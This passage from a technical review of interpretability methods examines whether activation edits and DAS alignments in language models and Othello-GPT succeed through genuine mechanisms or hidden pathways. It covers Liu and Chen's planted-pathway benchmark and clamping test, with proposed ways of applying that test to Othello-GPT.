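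This result holds only if the remainder is left at its reduced length. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and when the remainder is rescaled to that length, the output is 5 again. The same happens with the illusory direction, because the output is a single weighted sum and every remainder points the same way. The copying network is therefore not evidence that the test wrongly rejects good directions or that it can detect bad ones.

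Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction switched only about 4% of predictions, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also note that the log-odds can halve when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, a negligible change. But GPT-2 started with average odds of about 33 to 1. Halving the log-odds would reduce them to about 6 to 1, which is a real effect even though the prediction stays the same.

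Makelov and colleagues also found illusory directions that made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, misplace a landmark. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the answer from the other prompt, and would probably not work for any other fact.

Another reading of the MLP result is that the layer contains two effects that normally cancel. Grant and colleagues give an example of how this could work:

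$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

On natural inputs $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, so their effects cancel and $h_3$ and $h_4$ determine the output. Changing $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ to $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ breaks this cancellation and turns the output from 1 to $-1$, although no unit was silent beforehand. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation possible but unlikely to be widespread. Whether the units are silent or cancel each other matters little for a claim about ordinary runs, because the layer as a whole contributes almost nothing to this decision in either case.

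### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS normally uses a linear change of coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that limit. Its version passes activations through an invertible nonlinear map, swaps some of the resulting coordinates between two inputs, and maps the result back. Training adjusts the map until the network's output after the swap matches the output of a hypothesised algorithm after the same swap.

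They prove that some map of this kind can align any network with any algorithm for the task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Some activation at each layer leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations identify both inputs, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's answer and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, even if no part of the network does.

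The problem appeared in experiments even without the last assumption. The authors aligned language models of 31 to 410 million parameters with an algorithm for a task like the one about Anna and Tom. Models with random weights, which cannot do the task, aligned perfectly at every size. With linear maps, the alignment was close to perfect only for the trained model.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the maps failed on the new names. They conclude that a successful alignment means little without some assumption about how the network encodes information.

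Requiring the map to be linear removes much, but not all, of this freedom. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female and has no effect on anything. A separate direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A patch along a direction halfway between the two would let the subject's gender determine the verb, as in "the woman are", although gender has no effect on the verb in the unpatched model.

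The direction that controls the verb is in regular use, unlike the dormant direction in the copying network. The patch therefore need not activate anything unusual, so a check for silent units would not detect it. Using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, DAS found such spurious features in trained models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

### What carries over to a probe trained on the board

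These results apply less to Li and colleagues' edits. DAS and the nonlinear maps learn from the model's outputs, so training favours any route that gives the right answer, including a wrong mechanism. Li and colleagues trained their probes and optimised their edits to match the board state, without using the model's outputs.

Training the probe on the property makes the subspace illusion much less likely. In the copying network, a probe trained to read $x$ can use $h_1$ and $h_3$, which both equal $x$, but not $h_2$, which is always zero. An edit through a probe that used both would change $h_3$, which the output depends on, and harmlessly change $h_1$ as well. If the probe used only $h_1$, the edit would change the probe's reading but not the output. Such a probe is therefore more likely to produce a failed edit than a false success.

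The probe does not select directions that give the right output, but it can lead an edit into a dormant direction by accident. If $h_2$ is zero throughout training, the probe's weight on it receives no gradient, so without a penalty on large weights, the weight keeps its random starting value. An edit through the probe would then push $h_2$ as well, by an arbitrary amount and in an arbitrary direction.

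The nonlinear maps are also a less direct threat than the word "nonlinear" suggests. Li and colleagues' probe did badly on an untrained network, whereas Sutter and colleagues' maps aligned untrained networks perfectly. A probe with no access to the moves cannot learn which activations produce them. The older worry about flexible probes still applies, because such a probe can compute part of the board itself.

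The flexibility was not necessary in this case, since vector edits work about as well. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites Othello-GPT as an example of a nonlinear representation, but also cites Nanda and colleagues' contrary result.

Hidden pathways are still a concern, and were in effect what Nanda worried about. But an accidental pathway would have to produce the legal moves for 2,000 different targets, not just one correct sign.

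The benchmark could catch some faulty edits but not others. For example, the line-detecting neuron $\text{ReLU}(e + t + m - 2)$ responds to an empty square, an opposing disc and a friendly disc in a row. Suppose an edit pushes $t$, the signal for the opposing disc, to 2.5 instead of 1. If there is no friendly disc, the neuron outputs $1 + 2.5 + 0 - 2 = 1.5$ instead of zero and supports an illegal move. The low error rates suggest that this rarely changed the ranking. If all three conditions hold, the neuron outputs 2.5 instead of 1, but the move is legal and ranks highly, so the benchmark would not detect that the neuron was far outside its usual range.

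A backup circuit would be harder to rule out. Training with dropout may have given the network spare ways of using the board as well as spare copies of it. If some neurons can compute legal moves from the board but are inactive in ordinary games, a strong edit might activate them. The network would then predict the right moves for every target board, including impossible ones.

### The same edit can support one claim and not another

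Such a backup circuit would undermine only the claim that the network chooses its moves in ordinary games by turning a board into legal moves, not the claim that it can do this. It also would not matter to someone who only wanted to control the network. Grant and colleagues therefore judge whether an edit is harmful relative to a particular claim. Liu and Chen call an edit "pernicious for natural-mechanism claims" if its result depends on later computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same output.

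ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that a model gives a new answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Other researchers had found that it works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that in many layers of GPT-2 XL, ROME has nearly the same effect as an edit along a single direction, and that this edit depends on the part of the direction that does not affect later layers. ROME's success in changing the answer therefore does not show that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer.

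In Othello-GPT, the edits prove that changing the activations can control the model's moves, and they are strong evidence that the network can compute moves from a board. Evidence that it does so in ordinary play has to come partly from ordinary games. Singh and colleagues provided some by setting line-detecting neurons to zero, which made the matching moves less likely. That is also an intervention, but probably a milder one, because a neuron that detects a rare pattern is already close to zero in most positions.

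## Tests on models with a planted wrong mechanism

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful edits worked through a hidden pathway, so nobody can check a test meant to detect them. Liu and Chen therefore added hidden pathways to pretrained language models, so that they could switch the pathways off, rerun an edit and see whether it still succeeded. They used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

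In both tasks, the model chooses between two words. In the agreement task, it continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Each prompt has a partner that differs only in the number or gender of the subject. An intervention changes the activation at one layer and one token, and succeeds if the model then gives the partner's answer. The margin $LD$ is the model's score for one answer minus its score for the other, so its sign shows which answer the model chooses.

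### How the pathways work

A planted unit reads the input $x$ to one of the later MLP layers, at the last token, and computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

where $u$ is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set $b$ slightly above the highest value that $u \cdot x$ reaches on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs exactly zero on all of those prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. If the highest natural value is 3 and $b$ is 3.2, an edit that pushes $u \cdot x$ to 4.2 makes the unit output 1.

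Each configuration has 24 such units. Half read directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so an edit can switch them on by going too far in an ordinary direction. The other half read directions in which natural activations hardly vary, like the dormant direction in Makelov and colleagues' copying network. Some units push towards the answer that normally goes with their direction, and the rest push one way or the other at random.

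Liu and Chen built four families of pathway, which differ in what the units act on:

- **Silent** pathways are new units that act directly on the model's output scores.
- **Hijack** pathways drive one existing neuron that has a large effect on the answer.
- **Distributed** pathways drive 64 such neurons.
- **In-range** pathways drive 128 existing neurons but never push any of them outside its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

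The first three are visible in single neurons, because at least one neuron takes a value that it hardly ever has on natural prompts.

To label an intervention, Liu and Chen compare the margin with the pathways on, $LD$, and with the pathways off, $LD_{\text{off}}$. They call the intervention pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the margin:

$$\text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{off}}) > \tfrac{1}{2}|LD|$$

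An edit is called a wrong-mechanism success if it succeeds with the pathways on but the answer flips when they are off. Suppose an edit is meant to make the margin positive and produces a margin of 2. If the margin without the pathways is 0.5, the edit is pathway-dominated but would have succeeded without them. If the margin without the pathways is $-1$, the edit is a wrong-mechanism success.

### Why distance from natural activations is a poor warning

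Liu and Chen first tested whether an edit that relies on a planted pathway leaves the edited activation unusually far from natural ones. They measured the edited activation's distance to the nearest natural activation and, as Grant and colleagues had done, its distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations (local PCA).

Each measure was evaluated by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

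On the gender task, the scores for both distances were between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and every family of pathway. Edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than edits that succeeded genuinely.

Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway can flip the model's answer after a small edit, while success through the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. For example, if a pathway flips the answer after an edit of length 2 and the model's own mechanism flips it after an edit of length 5, most of the short successful edits will have used the pathway. When they included unsuccessful edits and looked for pathway-dominated ones, nearest-neighbour distance did better than chance, at 0.53 to 0.84. Large edits switch on more pathways, but that doesn't help to decide which successful edits to trust.

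On the agreement task in the two Pythia models, both distances were close to chance (0.47 to 0.62), so a researcher could not reverse the rule and distrust short moves either.

Grant and colleagues' more direct test adds the unusual part of an edited activation to other natural activations. Its results were also inconsistent, with AUROCs ranging from 0.23 to 0.87.

These results weaken a common argument for trusting such edits. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edits to the language model Gemma 3 left activations almost parallel to the originals (cosine similarity above 0.99) and close to them in length. It also reports that shifts of similar size at other token positions did not have the same effect. The second finding is good evidence against general disruption, but neither finding rules out a hidden pathway that responds to that particular edit.

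### The clamping test

Liu and Chen's own detector ignores the edited activation and tests whether the answer depends on unusual activity in later layers. They call its score the hidden-pathway contribution (HPC). It requires no knowledge of where the pathways are:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and group them by the answer it gives.
2. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, from the 0.1 to the 99.9 percentile.
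3. Apply the edit, let the model finish, and record the answer and the margin $LD$.
4. Apply the same edit again, but clamp the later neurons to the ranges for that answer. A neuron above its range moves down to the top of it, and a neuron below moves up to the bottom. Clamp one layer at a time, so that each layer receives input from clamped layers.
5. Record the new margin, $LD_{\text{clamp}}$, and compute how much of the old one has disappeared:

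$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{clamp}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |LD|}$$

A score of 1 means that the edit lost as much margin as the model typically has on a natural prompt.

One example is the network from the last section that computes $y = x_1 + 5\,\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$. Its hidden term is always zero on natural inputs, so clamping sets the term to zero. Its outputs on those inputs are $-1$ and $1$, so the typical margin is 1. Each edit below is meant to make a negative output positive.

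| Edited activation | Output | Output after clamping | HPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $x_1$ changed, $(1, 0.1)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only $x_2$ changed, $(-1, 1.5)$ | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Gradient edit, $(-0.05, 1.05)$ | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.25 |

The test separates the genuine edit from the other two. The gradient edit's success depends entirely on the hidden term, but its score is only 0.25 because the edit produced such a small margin. Anyone who flags only scores above 1 would miss it.

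The table compares how well the clamping test and local PCA distance find wrong-mechanism successes. For visible pathways, it gives the range over the three families. The last column is for a variant that moves each later layer's activations towards nearby natural ones before clamping them.

| Model and task | Visible: distance | Visible: clamping | In-range: distance | In-range: clamping | In-range: move, then clamp |
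|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
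| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The good scores on visible pathways partly reflect how the test was built. A silent unit's natural range is zero, so clamping it has almost the same effect as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen assigned the labels. They treat the visible families as a sanity check and the in-range family as the real test, where clamping alone often does little better than guessing. Moving activations towards natural ones before clamping helps a lot in the Pythia models, but no version worked reliably for Qwen on the gender task.

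Clamping only the neurons that are nearly always inactive on natural prompts was not enough either. It scored 0.51 to 0.77 on the hijack and distributed pathways, which work through neurons that are active in ordinary use.

The exact figures are also less stable than the table suggests. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions for GPT-2's gender task instead of averaging over configurations, clamping scored 0.68 to 0.77 on the visible pathways. Rerunning one configuration on a different graphics card cut the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76. Clamping still did better than local PCA distance in both comparisons.

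### Optimised edits often use the planted pathways

Liu and Chen used DAS to train one set of directions on the model with the pathways in place and another on the unmodified model. They then tested both sets with the pathways present. The table gives the percentage of successes that were pathway-dominated, over the three visible families.

| Model | Gender: trained without pathways | Gender: trained with pathways | Agreement: trained without pathways | Agreement: trained with pathways |
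|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56–77 | 90–95 | 2–3 | 0.2–7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 39–53 | 81–91 | 2–3 | 17–26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 47–63 | 86–97 | 13–24 | 46–47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31–60 | 95–100 | 4–13 | 47–76 |

On the gender task, when DAS was trained with the planted pathways present, 81–100% of its successes relied on them. A researcher would have learned almost nothing from a high success rate about how the model normally chooses a pronoun. On the agreement task, GPT-2's own signal is strong, and DAS mostly used that instead. In-range pathways accounted for fewer successes, 6–25% on the gender task.

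Liu and Chen also ran DAS without access to most of the genuine signal. They excluded the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most, along with the direction that DAS had found on the unmodified model. On the gender task, DAS still succeeded on 8–26% of examples with visible pathways, and 76–100% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

They then added a penalty to the training loss on GPT-2. The penalty grows as activity in later MLP layers moves away from its values on natural prompts with the intended answer. Grant and colleagues had instead penalised the distance of the edited activation itself.

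On the gender task, the new penalty cut the pathway-dominated share from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7% for visible pathways, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. DAS could evidently find the model's own mechanism, but without the penalty its objective did not favor that mechanism.

The penalty made the restricted searches succeed less often, but 92–100% of their remaining successes on the gender task were still pathway-dominated. Liu and Chen tested the penalty at only one layer of GPT-2, so it may work less well elsewhere.

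### Models without planted pathways

Planted pathways show what can happen but not how often it happens naturally, so Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the four unmodified models and counted the successes with an HPC above 1. They included the task about Anna and Tom for every model except Pythia-1.4B. For full patches, mean-difference edits and ordinary DAS, the share with an HPC above 1 was at most 0.8% for every model and task.

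Restricted searches also showed no sign of a problem in most models. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS succeeded on 24–33% of examples when it could not use the single direction of greatest variation or the direction it had found before. None of those 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1, probably because the genuine signal is spread over more directions than the search excluded.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 restricted successes had an HPC above 1 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded. On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from edits at the last token and involved neurons that are active in ordinary use but had been pushed outside their range by the edit.

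Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because there is no switch to confirm them. Later layers may also compensate when a researcher clamps earlier ones, which would distort the score.

The low percentages are reassuring only to the extent that the test can detect wrong mechanisms, so Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. It detected 80–94% of those that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. So standard edits to these models rarely depend on single neurons leaving their natural range, but they could often depend on unusual combinations of in-range activations without the test showing it. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and only every second layer in the two largest models.

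### Optimising for an output and optimising for a probe

Liu and Chen did not test a gradient edit through a probe, or any edit to Othello-GPT, so we can only infer what their results mean for the board edit.

The main difference is that DAS learns from the model's outputs, while the board edit uses only a probe's reading. The gradient of the DAS loss passes through all the layers after the edit, so training can favour edits that activate a hidden pathway if that pathway makes the intended output more likely. The gradient for the board edit passes only through the probe, so whether a pathway produces legal moves has no effect on the optimisation.

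This should remove most of the extra risk that comes from training with the pathways present, but not the risk of overshooting. The closest comparison in the benchmark is DAS trained on the unmodified model, where it also could not have selected the planted pathways. Even so, 31–77% of its gender-task successes with visible pathways were pathway-dominated. Liu and Chen multiplied each patch by a random factor between 0.2 and 4. About four fifths of such factors are above 1, so most patches overshot the value they were copying. Li and colleagues' edits, which have no size limit, may overshoot too.

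The comparison probably overstates the danger for Othello, because a push in a random direction has a good chance of producing the right word when there are only two options but is very unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves. The exception is a backup circuit, which an overshooting edit could switch on without any selection.

Results from Emneby and colleagues suggest that a bad probe usually makes an edit fail, rather than succeed for the wrong reason. In Llama-2-7B, the direction of their unregularised probe for birth year was 85° from the direction that DAS found, compared with 26° for the regularised probe. Editing along the unregularised probe's direction had almost no effect. DAS also found no direction that changed the model's answer when it searched only the 100 components that the unregularised probe weighted most heavily. But Emneby and colleagues copied only naturally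 occurring values, so their edits could not test what overshooting along those directions would do.

There is more direct evidence from Othello. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained new networks on Othello and on simpler variants of it, and compared three kinds of edit:

- a gradient edit through a nonlinear probe
- a single change along a linear probe's directions
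- an "inverse map", which takes a board and outputs an activation to replace the original

The probes and the map were fitted to ordinary pairs of boards and activations, not to the moves that an edit should produce. The score is $-1$ if the predictions on the squares where the legality of a move changes still match the old board, and $+1$ if they match the new one. In ordinary Othello, the three edits scored 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81.

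In one variant of Othello, players may place a disc next to any of their own discs, and discs never change colour. Legal moves still depend on the colours, and the probes read the board almost perfectly, but the gradient edit scored $-0.96$, the same as no edit. If gradient descent through a probe could easily find some pathway that produces the right moves, it should have done so here. Its success in ordinary Othello therefore probably depends on how that network uses its board.

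Brodjian and colleagues trained the inverse map to predict activations from boards, so for each board it should output something close to the average natural activation. An edit made with this map is unlikely to overshoot, and it worked about as well as the gradient edit. This suggests that an edit probably doesn't need to overshoot to succeed in Othello, although the gradient edit may still do so.

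### Running the clamping test on Othello-GPT

Nobody has published this test for Othello-GPT, but the network suits it well because a researcher can generate as many ordinary games as are needed to estimate the ranges. Liu and Chen had to estimate theirs from a limited set of similar prompts. Adapting the test to Othello-GPT mainly means changing the margin, the edit and the ranges.

Othello-GPT does not choose between two answers, so each move whose legality changes needs a margin of its own. In Nanda's runs, legal moves had log probabilities near $-2$ and illegal moves near $-11$. The midpoint is $-6.5$, so the margin for B4 could be

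$$LD_{B4} = \log p(B4) + 6.5$$

with a typical natural size of about 4.5. Suppose turning D4 white raises B4's log probability to $-3$, and clamping lowers it to $-9$. The margin falls from 3.5 to $-2.5$, and HPC is $6/4.5 = 1.3$. The edit would then depend on activity outside the natural range.

Li and colleagues' edit is awkward to test because they edit again after every layer. If the optimiser ran again during the clamped run, it could restore whatever the clamping had removed. To prevent this, the researcher should record the change made at each layer in the first run and add exactly the same changes in the second. Even then, clamping can't test the last change, because no neurons come after it. Starting with an edit at a single layer would be simpler, and Brodjian and colleagues got good results with one.

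The ranges for B4 should come from ordinary positions in which B4 is legal for any reason. Suppose the researcher uses only positions in which it is legal for the same reason as on the target board, with an opposing disc on C4 and a friendly one on D4. The neurons that detect this line would be active in all of those positions, so the bottom of their range would be above zero. Clamping could then switch them on and make B4 legal even if the edit had not. With this narrower set, the researcher should therefore clamp only values above the range.

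Singh and colleagues' decision trees could help to interpret the result, because they identify many of the neurons that detect particular lines. If the edit pushes such a neuron to 2.5 when its natural maximum is 1, clamping it to 1 should not stop the model from predicting the move as legal. The edit would have overshot, but it would not have needed the overshoot to succeed. If the model stops predicting the move as legal when the researcher clamps neurons unrelated to the move's line, a backup circuit becomes a serious possibility.

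The test would also need two controls. The first, for target boards that legal play can reach, is to clamp the network during real games that lead to the same board. Almost no margin should disappear in those games. The second is to plant pathways in Othello-GPT, such as a unit that raises B4 only when the signal for "D4 is mine" exceeds its natural maximum, and check that the test finds them. Some of the planted pathways should keep signals within their natural range, because clamping missed nearly all pathways of that kind in the language models.

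Adding Liu and Chen's penalty to the board edit would be risky, because the penalty pulls later activity towards what natural runs with the intended answer produce. In Othello-GPT, that would include activity in the neurons that make the model treat B4 as legal, so the edit would in effect be optimising for the move. Comparing later activity with activity from all ordinary positions, whatever moves are legal in them, would avoid most of this problem.
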